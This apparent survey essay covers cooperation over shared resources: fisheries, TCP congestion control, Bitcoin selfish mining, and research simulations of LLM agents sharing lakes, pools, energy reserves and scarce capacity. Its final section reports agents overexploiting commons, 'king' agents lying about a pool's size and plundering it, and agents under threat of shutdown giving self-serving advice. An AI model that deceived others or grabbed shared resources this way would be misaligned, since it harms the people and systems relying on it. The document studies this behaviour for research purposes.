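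But the samples are small, partly because the pandemic cut short the sessions with customised and mixed groups. Across both kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

Delegation also made earnings more unequal. Suppose a group has one program that never pays, one that always pays 4, and four that always pay 2. The group collects exactly 120. The first program's owner keeps 40 units, the second's keeps nothing, and the others keep 20 each. If the second owner had played directly, they would probably have stopped paying or protested, and the group might then have failed.

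A larger experiment by some of the same researchers was less favourable to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played online in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk. When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 a round, delegation made no significant difference to success. When they could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, and groups of programs did significantly worse.

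The programs made payments more often than people did, and with three payment levels they also paid more in total, so people had not programmed their agents to be selfish. With those three levels, however, groups of programs overshot the target in the first game, collecting 91.8 units on average. Terrucha and colleagues then gave the participants an unexpected second game and let them revise their programs. The average fell to 79.9, almost exactly the target, but the totals varied so much between groups that many still missed it.

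The high success rate among people playing for themselves is also surprising, because at a 50% risk a player can expect 20 units whether everyone pays an equal share or nobody pays. Only one of Milinski's ten groups succeeded at that risk. The later groups were smaller, played online and could adjust their payments in finer steps, so small details of the rules may matter as much as the risk.

The two delegation experiments differ in risk, group size and the programs on offer, so they don't strictly contradict each other. A fixed program protects a group from members changing their minds, but it can also prevent a useful correction. A person who sees that the pool is 2 units short in the last round can pay the difference. A program will do so only if its owner planned for that case, and if all four owners did, the group may pay for the same shortfall four times.

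## Field observation: village commons, Internet traffic and Bitcoin mining

Fishers, network users and Bitcoin miners usually have more to lose than a student playing with 40 euros, and they don't know when their dealings with each other will end. In the cases below, users with competing interests have kept a shared system working for years. It is less clear how much of their cooperation comes from self-interest, and researchers have given several competing answers for Internet traffic, the best-documented case.

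### Fisheries and pastures

Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares irrigation systems, forests, pastures and fisheries that their users managed themselves, drawing largely on other people's fieldwork. One success is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 fishers worked there from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, and a local cooperative spent about ten years trying out rules to stop the fighting.

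The cooperative's members settled on a rotation. They list the fishers who may take part and name the fishing sites, which they space so that one net doesn't block the next. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting site. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from then until May. The fish migrate along the coast, so the rotation gives everyone a similar chance at the good sites.

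The rule needs almost no policing. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there to notice anyone who has taken it. The others have reason to back that fisher up, because their own turns depend on the same rule.

At Bodrum, on the same coast, fishers failed to do this. Larger trawlers joined the small boats in the 1970s, and as tourism grew, charter boats and part-time fishers came too. These groups had different equipment and interests, and they never agreed on who could fish. Overfishing made the work less profitable.

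From contrasts like this one Ostrom drew eight design principles, which she found in most of the long-lived systems and often missing in the failures:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it
- rules that suit local conditions and match what users get to what they give
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious offences
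- cheap, quick ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users make their own rules
- for large systems, smaller organisations nested inside larger ones

Good rules can also make offenders pay for enforcement. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

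Self-interest explains much of this cooperation, but probably not all of it. Organising in Alanya took ten years, and a purely selfish fisher would have left that work to others. Villagers also know each other's families and often expect their children to live beside one another. Rival firms may deal with each other just as often without having any of these ties.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that bear on the eight principles. It found the principles well supported but split three of them in two, for instance by separating the boundary of the resource from that of the group. It also discussed criticisms of the principles, including that strict boundaries don't suit every community. For example, herders who follow the rain may need to use each other's land in a dry year.

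A harder problem is that surviving commons are easier to find than failed ones. Suppose 100 old irrigation systems survive, and 80 of them employ guards. If 800 of the 1,000 systems that ever existed had guards, then a tenth survived with or without them, and the survivors are no evidence that guards help. Ostrom and later researchers did include failures, which helps, but a fishery that collapsed in 1850 and left no records is unlikely to be in anyone's sample.

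### The congestion collapse of 1986

Internet traffic is a better test of cooperation between rivals than a village commons, because most people who share a link never meet and want nothing from each other except a share of its capacity.

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. A page of text that had taken half a second to send would have taken nearly seven minutes. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) calls this the first of a series of congestion collapses and traces the problem to the software that controlled how computers sent data.

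A computer sends data in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a busy network, acknowledgements come back late and at irregular intervals. Jacobson calculates that the round-trip time can vary by a factor of sixteen at 75% of capacity, while the timers that the standard suggested could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that load, senders repeated packets that were only late. The copies made the network busier, which delayed more packets and triggered more copies.

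The collapse was an engineering failure and not yet a tragedy of the commons, because nobody was being greedy and the senders were ruining their own transfers along with everyone else's.

### How a sender finds its share

Jacobson and Mike Karels rewrote the Berkeley version of TCP, the set of rules by which most computers send data reliably over the Internet. Each sender keeps a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The window starts at one packet and doubles every round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion, so it needs no message from the other senders. It then starts again from one packet, climbs quickly to half of its old window, and from there adds only one packet per round trip.

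Small steps up and large steps down also even out the shares. Ignoring the brief restart, suppose a link can carry 40 packets at a time and two senders have windows of 8 and 32. Both lose a packet and halve their windows, to 4 and 16. Each then adds one packet per round trip until the link is full again, at 14 and 26. The next loss takes them to 7 and 13, and they climb to 17 and 23. Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both cuts the gap in half. As long as both senders detect every loss, their windows approach 20 each without either sender knowing that the other exists.

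Jacobson tested the new code by having four machines at the laboratory each send a megabyte to Berkeley over one slow link, with settings he had chosen to cause congestion.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of these, repeats | 4,000 | 89 |
| Data delivered by each sender, kilobytes a second | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |

With the old code, unnecessary retransmissions took up about a quarter of the link's capacity. Jacobson remarks that if the senders had resent only the packets that were lost, they would still have filled the link with useful data, so their behaviour would have been antisocial but not self-destructive.

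All four machines changed their code together, so this test doesn't show whether one sender would have gained by changing alone. A trace of a single connection is more helpful. Over about ten seconds, the new code delivered 16 kilobytes a second and the old code 7. Part of the reform therefore benefited the sender that adopted it and could spread without cooperation. The halving creates the social dilemma, because once the network works, a sender that doesn't slow down takes capacity from those that do.

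### What selfish senders would do

Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002), in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, treated this as a game. Each sender could change how it sped up and slowed down, with the sole aim of getting as much data through as possible. They used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria.

With an older version of TCP called Reno, and routers that simply drop new packets when their queue is full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. With newer versions such as SACK, they were very inefficient.

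The difference comes from how much packet loss slows the sender. A Reno sender that loses several packets at once often has to stop and wait for its timer, so sending too aggressively slows it down. Under SACK (selective acknowledgement), the receiver reports which packets are missing, and the sender resends them and carries on. Engineers made losses easier to recover from, which also removed much of the penalty for causing them.

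*Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems* (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004) gives the formula behind the SACK result. If a sender adds α packets per round trip and all the others together add A, its share of the link is α/(A + α). With ten senders that each add one packet, everyone gets 10%. If one sender adds two instead, it gets 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten add two, each is back to 10%, but they overshoot the link's capacity faster and lose more packets. Each sender can still gain by raising α further, so selfish senders would go on raising it without limit, which amounts to switching congestion control off.

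A user can also cheat while every connection obeys the rules. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) describes download programs that open several connections at once. If one of ten users opens four connections and the others open one each, that user gets 4/13 of the link, or 31%. In the model, users who care only about their own downloads all open as many connections as they are allowed, and the amount of data they must send to fill the link grows without bound as that limit rises. If users also want to limit how much they send, the waste stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues think this may partly explain why such programs haven't brought the network down.

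How far selfish senders go depends on how much a lost packet matters to them. Kelly, Floyd and Shenker (2003), in *Patterns of Congestion Collapse*, work this out for n greedy senders on one link, where losing a packet costs a sender a times as much as delivering one is worth. If a is below n − 1 and every delivered packet is worth the same, the share of packets that go missing in equilibrium is

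1 − (n/(n − 1)) × a/(1 + a).

With 100 senders, about half of all packets are lost when a = 1, and 91% are lost when a = 0.1. The link's capacity does not appear in the formula, so a faster link would not reduce the loss rate.

This is less harmful than it sounds on a single link, since the link still carries a full load. The damage comes in larger networks, where a packet that crosses one busy link and is dropped at the next has wasted capacity on the first. Kelly and colleagues call this a dead packet, and a network full of them can deliver very little even though every link is busy.

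### Why the collapse did not follow

After SACK spread, greedy users could exploit it, yet the Internet kept working. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, quotes the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou's version of the puzzle: "Of which game is TCP/IP congestion control the Nash equilibrium?"

Christin and colleagues suggest that people may settle for a near-equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. Suppose n senders each add one packet per round trip, and a sender can raise this by at most K packets. Its gain is then at most K/n of the link's capacity. With 1,000 senders and K = 1, that is at most 0.1%, which may not be worth the trouble of changing the software.

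But this way of counting makes the argument look stronger than it is. An honest sender among 1,000 starts with only a tenth of a percent of the link, so this cheat nearly doubles its speed, and someone waiting for a large download would notice. The explanation works better for people whose connection is already fast enough for what they are doing, and it depends heavily on the software being troublesome to change.

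Avramopoulos instead attributes cooperation to the threat of retaliation. He models congestion control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which senders use it only as long as the others do, and abandon it to punish anyone who stops. He concludes that users must be looking ahead, because short-sighted ones would have switched to something more aggressive.

This is sound game theory, but it seems a poor description of most Internet users. Players in the model see what the others did in each period, but a real sender sees only that packets are missing and can't tell whether the cause is a cheat, a busy evening or a faulty cable. Many transfers are over in seconds, and the next one may share its links with different senders. Retaliation is more plausible between a few large companies that send much of the traffic and can measure one another's behaviour over months.

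We can also explain ordinary users' restraint without assuming foresight, because they never chose an algorithm. Jacobson's code went into the Berkeley operating system, later systems included similar code, and most people don't know it is there. Akella and colleagues themselves suggested that users may find it hard to make their machines behave greedily.

That moves the question to the people who write the software. Suppose one supplier's system runs on a fraction s of the senders on a link, and the supplier doubles the rate at which they all speed up. The formula for SACK gives each of these senders 2/(1 + s) times its old share. That factor is almost 2 for a single user among thousands, 1.43 for a supplier with 40% of the senders, and exactly 1, with extra losses, for a supplier with all of them. A large supplier's customers bear much of the congestion it causes, so it gains less from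 aggressive software than a single customer would by acting alone.

Routers can also remove the incentive to flood a link. Under fair queueing, which goes back to the engineer John Nagle, a router keeps a separate queue for each sender and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that floods the link mostly delays itself. Shenker argues more generally in *Making Greed Work in Networks* that the results selfish users get depend crucially on how switches schedule their traffic.

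But fair queueing can hardly explain the Internet's first decades. As late as 2007, López, Fernández and Cholvi reported in *A game theoretic comparison of TCP and digital fountain based protocols* that most routers still served packets in order of arrival, and thought that separate queues might demand too much processing from the busiest routers. Kelly and colleagues show that even with fair queueing, a greedy sender may overshoot if the available capacity changes unpredictably, and that in some networks with several busy links, fair queueing gets less useful data through than serving packets in order of arrival.

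A router can penalize senders that fill its queue without keeping a record of anyone's behaviour. Akella and colleagues found that a simple mechanism based on one called CHOKe restores efficiency. The router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from its queue and drops both if they belong to the same sender, so a sender with more packets in the queue gets caught more often.

Engineers can also make selfish behavior less harmful instead of restraining it. López and colleagues first simulated selfish hosts that resend after a fixed 0.4 seconds, and found the same social dilemma as on the four-agent server. They then replaced resending with a fountain code, which turns a file into an endless stream of different packets. A receiver can rebuild the file from any set of these packets that is slightly larger than the file, typically by 2% to 5%, so almost no packet that arrives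 is wasted. Every host now sends as fast as it can, and the hosts do about as well as under TCP. However, the model has only one bottleneck. On a longer route, the same hosts would fill the earlier links with packets that get dropped further on.

Of these explanations, defaults seem to fit the history best, at least for ordinary users. If that explanation is right, we should expect trouble when a company that controls its own software has a reason to change it.

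### When a large company changes its algorithm

The sender decides how fast to send data, so a company that delivers video or web pages can choose the congestion control algorithm for all of that traffic without its users doing anything. Google engineers published one such algorithm, BBR, in 2016. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) cites recent estimates that BBR controls about 40% of Internet traffic by volume.

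BBR's main rival is CUBIC, which descends from Jacobson's method. CUBIC speeds up until a packet goes missing, then cuts its window by 30%. BBR instead estimates the link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time, and sends at a matching rate.

In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) put ten senders on an emulated 100-megabit-per-second link and tested every mix of CUBIC and the first version of BBR. The BBR senders took more than their share of the bandwidth, especially when they were in the minority.

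The shares also swung back and forth. If a BBR sender hasn't measured a shorter round trip for ten seconds, it cuts its rate to almost nothing for 200 milliseconds so that the router's queue can drain and it can measure the delay on an empty path. CUBIC senders don't pause, so the queue may never empty. In one run, this made BBR's estimate of the delay about 34% too high. The higher estimate let BBR keep more packets in transit, and it crowded out CUBIC for the next ten seconds. By the next measurement, little CUBIC traffic was left in the queue, so BBR estimated the delay correctly and its share fell. Later versions of BBR swing less, but Scherrer and colleagues find that they still have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness.

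BBR's extra share looks like a side effect of how it measures delay, and nothing in these experiments suggests that anyone designed it to crowd out rivals. Either way, if the first companies to switch gain the most, the rest have a reason to follow, and the advantage shrinks as they do. So far this has changed how companies divide the network's capacity, but the network still works.

Rivals would find it hard to write an agreement about this. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* warns that small adjustments within one version of BBR can significantly change how the algorithm behaves, and that some researchers don't say which version they mean. A promise to "use BBR fairly" would therefore leave a lot unspecified.

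### Bitcoin miners and the 51% pool

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public ledger and no central operator. Miners compete to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of payments to the ledger. Their chance of winning is proportional to their computing power, and in 2014 the winner of each block received 25 new bitcoins. Bitcoin software accepts the longest valid chain of blocks as the true ledger. Anyone with more than half of the computing power can therefore build a longer chain than all the other miners combined, undo their own recent payments and shut out other miners' blocks.

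Bitcoin miners are rivals, since only one can win each block. But they share a strong interest in keeping the ledger trustworthy. They earn bitcoins, which are worth little if people stop trusting the ledger, and their specialised machines have few other uses.

Many miners join pools, which share out the winnings. About 144 blocks appear each day, so a miner with 0.01% of the network's computing power would wait about 69 days on average for a win. In a pool, the same miner gets a small, steady income. GHash.io, a pool run by the company CEX.IO, charged no fees and grew quickly. Its share of the network's computing power neared half in January 2014, then fell after miners urged each other to leave.

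On 13 June 2014, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote on the blog *Hacking, Distributed* that the mining pool GHash.io had reached 51% of Bitcoin's mining power. The developer Peter Todd announced that he had sold half of his bitcoins. The hardware company BitFury, which had many machines in the pool, moved some of them out. In July, GHash.io promised to keep its share below 40%, the news site CoinDesk reported.

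The response looks like self-interest. Members of GHash.io could leave without losing much income, because even a pool with a tenth of the computing power finds about 14 blocks a day, which provides fairly steady earnings. But one small miner's departure makes almost no difference to the ledger's safety, so a purely selfish miner might have stayed to avoid fees and let the others go. Some of those who left probably cared about Bitcoin as a project. BitFury had a simpler choice because it was large enough for its own decision to affect the ledger's safety.

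The pool may never have had a majority of the computing power. Outsiders estimate a pool's share by counting its blocks, and only about 72 blocks appear in 12 hours. A pool with 45% of the computing power would by luck find more than half of them about one time in six.

Eyal and Sirer had already shown that a pool can be dangerous well below half. In "Majority Is Not Enough", which they first circulated in 2013, a pool that finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one. The other miners go on working on a chain that is already out of date. When they begin to catch up, the pool publishes its longer chain, and their work is wasted. If the pool has only one secret block and the others find one too, it publishes at once, and the outcome depends on which block the remaining miners build on. Let γ be the fraction of them that build on the pool's block. Withholding blocks then raises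 the pool's share of the rewards if its share of computing power is above

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

This is one third if γ is 0 and one quarter if γ is 1/2. Their formula for the pool's rewards gives these figures:

| Pool's share of computing power | Share of rewards, γ = 0 | Share of rewards, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 30% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 48% | 53% |

Honest mining is therefore not always the best response to honest mining by others. GHash.io's promised cap was above the level at which withholding blocks would be profitable.

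The calculation counts only shares of the rewards. At first a withholding pool wins a larger share of a smaller total, because the wasted blocks slow the whole system down. It profits only after the system makes the puzzle easier, and the difficulty is normally adjusted about every two weeks. Until then, other miners may notice an unusual number of discarded blocks, and the price of bitcoins may fall. These risks may be enough to keep a large pool honest, but the calculation omits them, and nobody knows exactly how large they are.

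### What the three systems have in common

| | Alanya fishery | Internet traffic | Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Fishers on the list | Anyone with a connection | Anyone with a machine |
| Who can notice overuse | The fisher whose turn it was | The router, seldom other users | Anyone who counts blocks, unless a pool hides which are its own |
| Cheapest response | Confront a neighbour | Drop the sender's packets | Move machines to another pool |
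| What users do by default | Go to the next site | Run the algorithm that came with the system | Build on the longest valid chain |

Internet traffic and Bitcoin mining lack clear boundaries, the first principle on Ostrom's list. Boundaries may matter most where overuse does lasting damage. A fishery can't survive unlimited entry, because every new boat takes fish that won't come back. When a newcomer joins a network link, the senders divide its capacity among more users, and the link recovers as soon as they slow down.

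In Alanya and in Bitcoin mining, users can see overuse and lose very little by responding to it, so they have less reason to leave the response to others. Internet users had neither advantage for many years. They couldn't see who was overusing a link, and most routers didn't single out the culprit. Software defaults seem to have made up for this, which suggests that a system can do without an effective penalty if few users ever face the choice to cheat. Relying on defaults would be less safe with users who write their own software.

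None of these comparisons isolates a cause. Alanya had a short list of fishers, visible sites and a fair rotation all at once, so we can't tell which of these it needed. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a village with thriving pasture can better afford a guard. GHash.io's share might have fallen without any protest, since it had varied before. Near-equilibrium, retaliation and defaults would each explain why the Internet hasn't collapsed from congestion. To separate them, an operator would have to give half of its users an easy way to turn congestion control off, which could cause a collapse.

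## Simulations of AI agents sharing a limited resource

Researchers can let a simulated resource collapse as often as they like without damaging a real network. From 2017 they did so with reinforcement learning, in which a program starts by acting more or less at random and learns to repeat whatever earns it rewards. In Gathering, a game built by Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, two programs collected apples and could fire a beam that knocked the other out of play for a while. They learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. The same year, Julien Pérolat and colleagues put a dozen programs in an orchard where apples grew back faster if others were left nearby, and never grew back in a patch that had been picked bare. As the programs got better at picking, they stripped the orchard. Later in training they learned to drive one another off with the beam, and the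 apples recovered because fewer programs were picking. These programs learned only from rewards. A large language model is trained on text that includes a good deal about overfishing, so one might expect it to do better.

### A month on the lake

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GovSim, a game that many later researchers have adapted. Five LLM agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month has four steps:

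1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once and publishes them.
3. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake is dead. Otherwise the game runs for 12 months.

Suppose the lake is full. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the group can do the same every month and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If each catches 20, the lake is empty after one month.

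Now suppose one agent catches 20 tons and the other four catch 10 each. Together they take 60, and the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. To refill the lake, the group must leave 50 tons in it the next month, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20 and the others get 16, so overfishing benefits an agent as long as the others catch less to let the lake recover.

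### From GPT-4 to newer models

In 2024 simulations of AI agents fishing a shared lake, most groups depleted the fish. Only the largest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, sustained the fish population for the full simulated year. Weaker models did better when their instructions warned that the fish would decline if the group's total catch exceeded a stated amount.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery simulation three times per model and added models that Piatti's team had not tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

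| Model (five copies per group) | Months survived | Months survived with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

Discussion comes after the catch, so the groups that failed in the first month did so before they could talk. Their failure is weak evidence about whether they could have reached an agreement.

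The warning may also work less as a moral appeal than as a hint, since it contains the sustainable number. GPT-4o's groups already preserved the lake without the warning, but they caught only 71 tons per agent over the year, out of a possible 120. With the warning they caught 116, apparently because they now knew how much they could safely take.

Talking helped in mixed groups. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, the others proposed a limit of 10 tons, and it complied. All groups with this mix lasted 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one group in three lasted, and with three, the fish stock collapsed in the first month.

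The way a scenario is described also affects how agents behave. The same team replaced the fishery with a mathematically equivalent shared house, where the agents must clear away rubbish before it becomes unlivable. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-13B and both Llama-3 models had all ruined the lake within two months, but they kept the house livable for 12 months in every run. Some groups discussed taking turns, which none had done on the lake.

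Newer models usually preserve a plain commons when all the agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game with four agents, and five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the GovSim lake in a month. In Borah's game, an agent could take at most a quarter of the full pool and also earned money from whatever the group left in it, so small changes in the rules may be enough to make a failing model succeed.

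### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added a legislature to the fishery and required each of five agents to consume 7 units of fish a round. An agent whose catch and savings can't cover that drops out permanently. After fishing, agents can propose laws written as short Python programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and laws that win a majority bind everyone in later rounds. A law can cap catches, fine offenders, redistribute savings or expel a member.

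Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. A run counts as a success if the lake lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group has expelled someone.

| Lake capacity by the end | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
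| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

When fish were abundant, the success rate was 75.0% with laws and 52.5% without. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons made. When fish were scarce, laws made no significant difference.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually feeds only four agents, so the group must live off savings, expel someone or let someone starve. Bills whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of those bills passed.

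Rehm then took one expulsion law and varied how it appeared on the ballot. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full code didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. A single sentence of framing could also move the agents' own willingness to leave from 2.5% to 91%.

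Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the number of successes under the harshest conditions to 6 in 40, which wasn't a significant improvement. Extended reasoning raised it to 11, in every case after the group had shrunk. A starting treasury of 100 units also gave 11 successes, and in 10 of those all five agents survived. The treasury was large enough for every run to succeed, because a group that fishes sustainably is never more than 7 units short in a round, or 84 over the whole game. Most groups still failed, because they had to both restrain their fishing and pass a law to distribute the money.

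### A boss or a king

Real users of shared infrastructure rarely have equal power. In Borah's game, four agents draw on a pool of 120 dollars, which doubles after each round, up to 120 dollars, and collapses if less than 12 dollars remain. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. Borah compared four equal agents with groups in which one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take no more than anyone else, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

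Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The result for bosses is perhaps the most surprising, since a boss's only extra rights are to see the others' choices and go last. Groups of GPT-4o-mini went from five successes in five runs to none.

Because the agents knew how many rounds were left, a selfish king should have waited until the last round to plunder the pool, but the kings mostly did not exploit it this shrewdly. Suppose the three other agents take 15 dollars each, which leaves 75. A king that takes all of it earns 25 and ends the game. A king that takes 15 earns 5 plus a quarter of the remaining 60, or 20 in total, and the pool refills, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds. In the successful GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah shows, the kings roughly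 followed the strategy of waiting. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what remained and destroyed the pool in the first round.

GPT-4o-mini also answered all 50 questions correctly in a separate quiz on how much an agent could sustainably take, but it didn't act on this knowledge as king.

These figures come from five runs per model and condition. The models were set to give their most likely answer each time, so some runs may be near-copies of each other, and Llama-3.3-70B's groups with a king all died after exactly two rounds. The weaker agents also couldn't talk, punish the king or leave.

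### Draining a reserve that could have lasted

A collapse is a failure of cooperation only if the group could have avoided it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Draining the Energy Commons* by computing a sustainable path for the same system and comparing the agents with it.

Four copies of one model each manage an electricity user that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needs 10 at night. Each user is 2.75 short, and the group is 11 short. The agents can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60. It starts half full, the level at which it renews fastest. They can also switch off some of their demand or put daytime electricity into the reserve. Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going and told that heavy use can reduce future capacity. The agents can't communicate or see what the others draw.

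The researchers changed only how fast the reserve renews. The last three columns give the average shortfall below the half-full level over 24 rounds, with ten runs per entry.

| Fastest renewal per round | Group's need per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 11 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

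Groups run into trouble as soon as they need more electricity than the reserve can replace. In the last row, the gap is only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round. Leaving aside wear on the reserve, the group could have closed it if each agent had given up about 0.46 kilowatt-hours, less than 5% of its nightly demand. Instead, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve. They then had to take electricity from the ordinary grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the game, so they mostly hurt themselves.

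Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its current value. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. Self-interest could therefore explain the result only if combined with a short horizon. A misunderstanding of how the reserve renews could also produce it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10% but didn't help the other two models.

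### Competing under threat of shutdown

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes a simulation in which five small language models use energy for every word fragment they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down unless another agent donates some. A model with 9 billion parameters uses one and a half times as much energy per fragment as one with 4 billion. The agents had instructions to maximise their own energy in one condition and the group's total in the other.

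Agents told to maximise the total gave energy to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down by doing so. Agents told to compete rarely chose open sabotage when Hansen and colleagues made it available, but some gave self-serving advice in the daily round of recommendations. This suggests that the stated goal strongly affects behaviour even when the threat of shutdown is the same. These results are weaker evidence about shared infrastructure, because each agent holds its own energy and no agent can exhaust a common supply.

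### When capacity is scarce

Agents sharing a lake can see the damage and adjust the next month, but those sharing a busy network link or a charging station may have to decide simultaneously whether to use it. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this problem without communication between agents. In each round, N agents separately decide whether to request one unit from a system that can serve C of them. If no more than C agents request a unit, those who did gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C do, the system overloads, and those who held back gain the point instead.

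With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger commercial models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that models which receive the same history and reason alike tend to request the resource at the same time. If the demands of every pair of agents have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. For four agents, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the variance by 60%.

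There are reasons to doubt the comparison between large and small models. Mori and Johnson point out that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the prompts, which had a large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%. Two of the paper's figures also can't both be right if they describe the same runs. An overload among four agents requires at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have added to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a cluster whose average is 21%.

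Coin flipping is also a demanding standard for self-interested agents. If the other three flip fair coins, an agent that asks wins half the time and one that holds back wins only one time in eight, so a selfish agent would always ask. If all four follow the same equilibrium strategy, each asks about 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that. Agents that only want points have no reason to match the coins, because the rules award them points for staying away from a system that others are overloading.

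In March 2026, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reported a broader result: more sophisticated groups do worse when capacity is scarce and better when it is plentiful. "Sophisticated" here doesn't mean larger models. Johnson used seven agents built on very small ones, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and added three things in turn:

- a mixture of different models instead of identical ones
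- learning from wins and losses
- the ability to sense and join groups of similar agents

The agents never learn the resource's capacity. Each agent's model reads the recent demand figures and predicts the next one, and code outside the model turns that prediction into a probability that there will be room. The agent's "disposition" sets how far it follows this forecast, from doing the opposite at 0 to following it fully at 1. A weighted coin flip then determines whether the agent asks to use the resource.

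As a baseline, Johnson used seven agents that each requested the resource at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. These random agents caused the fewest overloads when C/N was at most about 0.5, while mixed groups of learning agents caused almost none when it was above about 0.6. The overload curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and the crossing point was similar for groups of 11 and 15 agents. At a capacity of one, the most sophisticated groups overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, although the agents that followed their forecasts still won 84% of the time.

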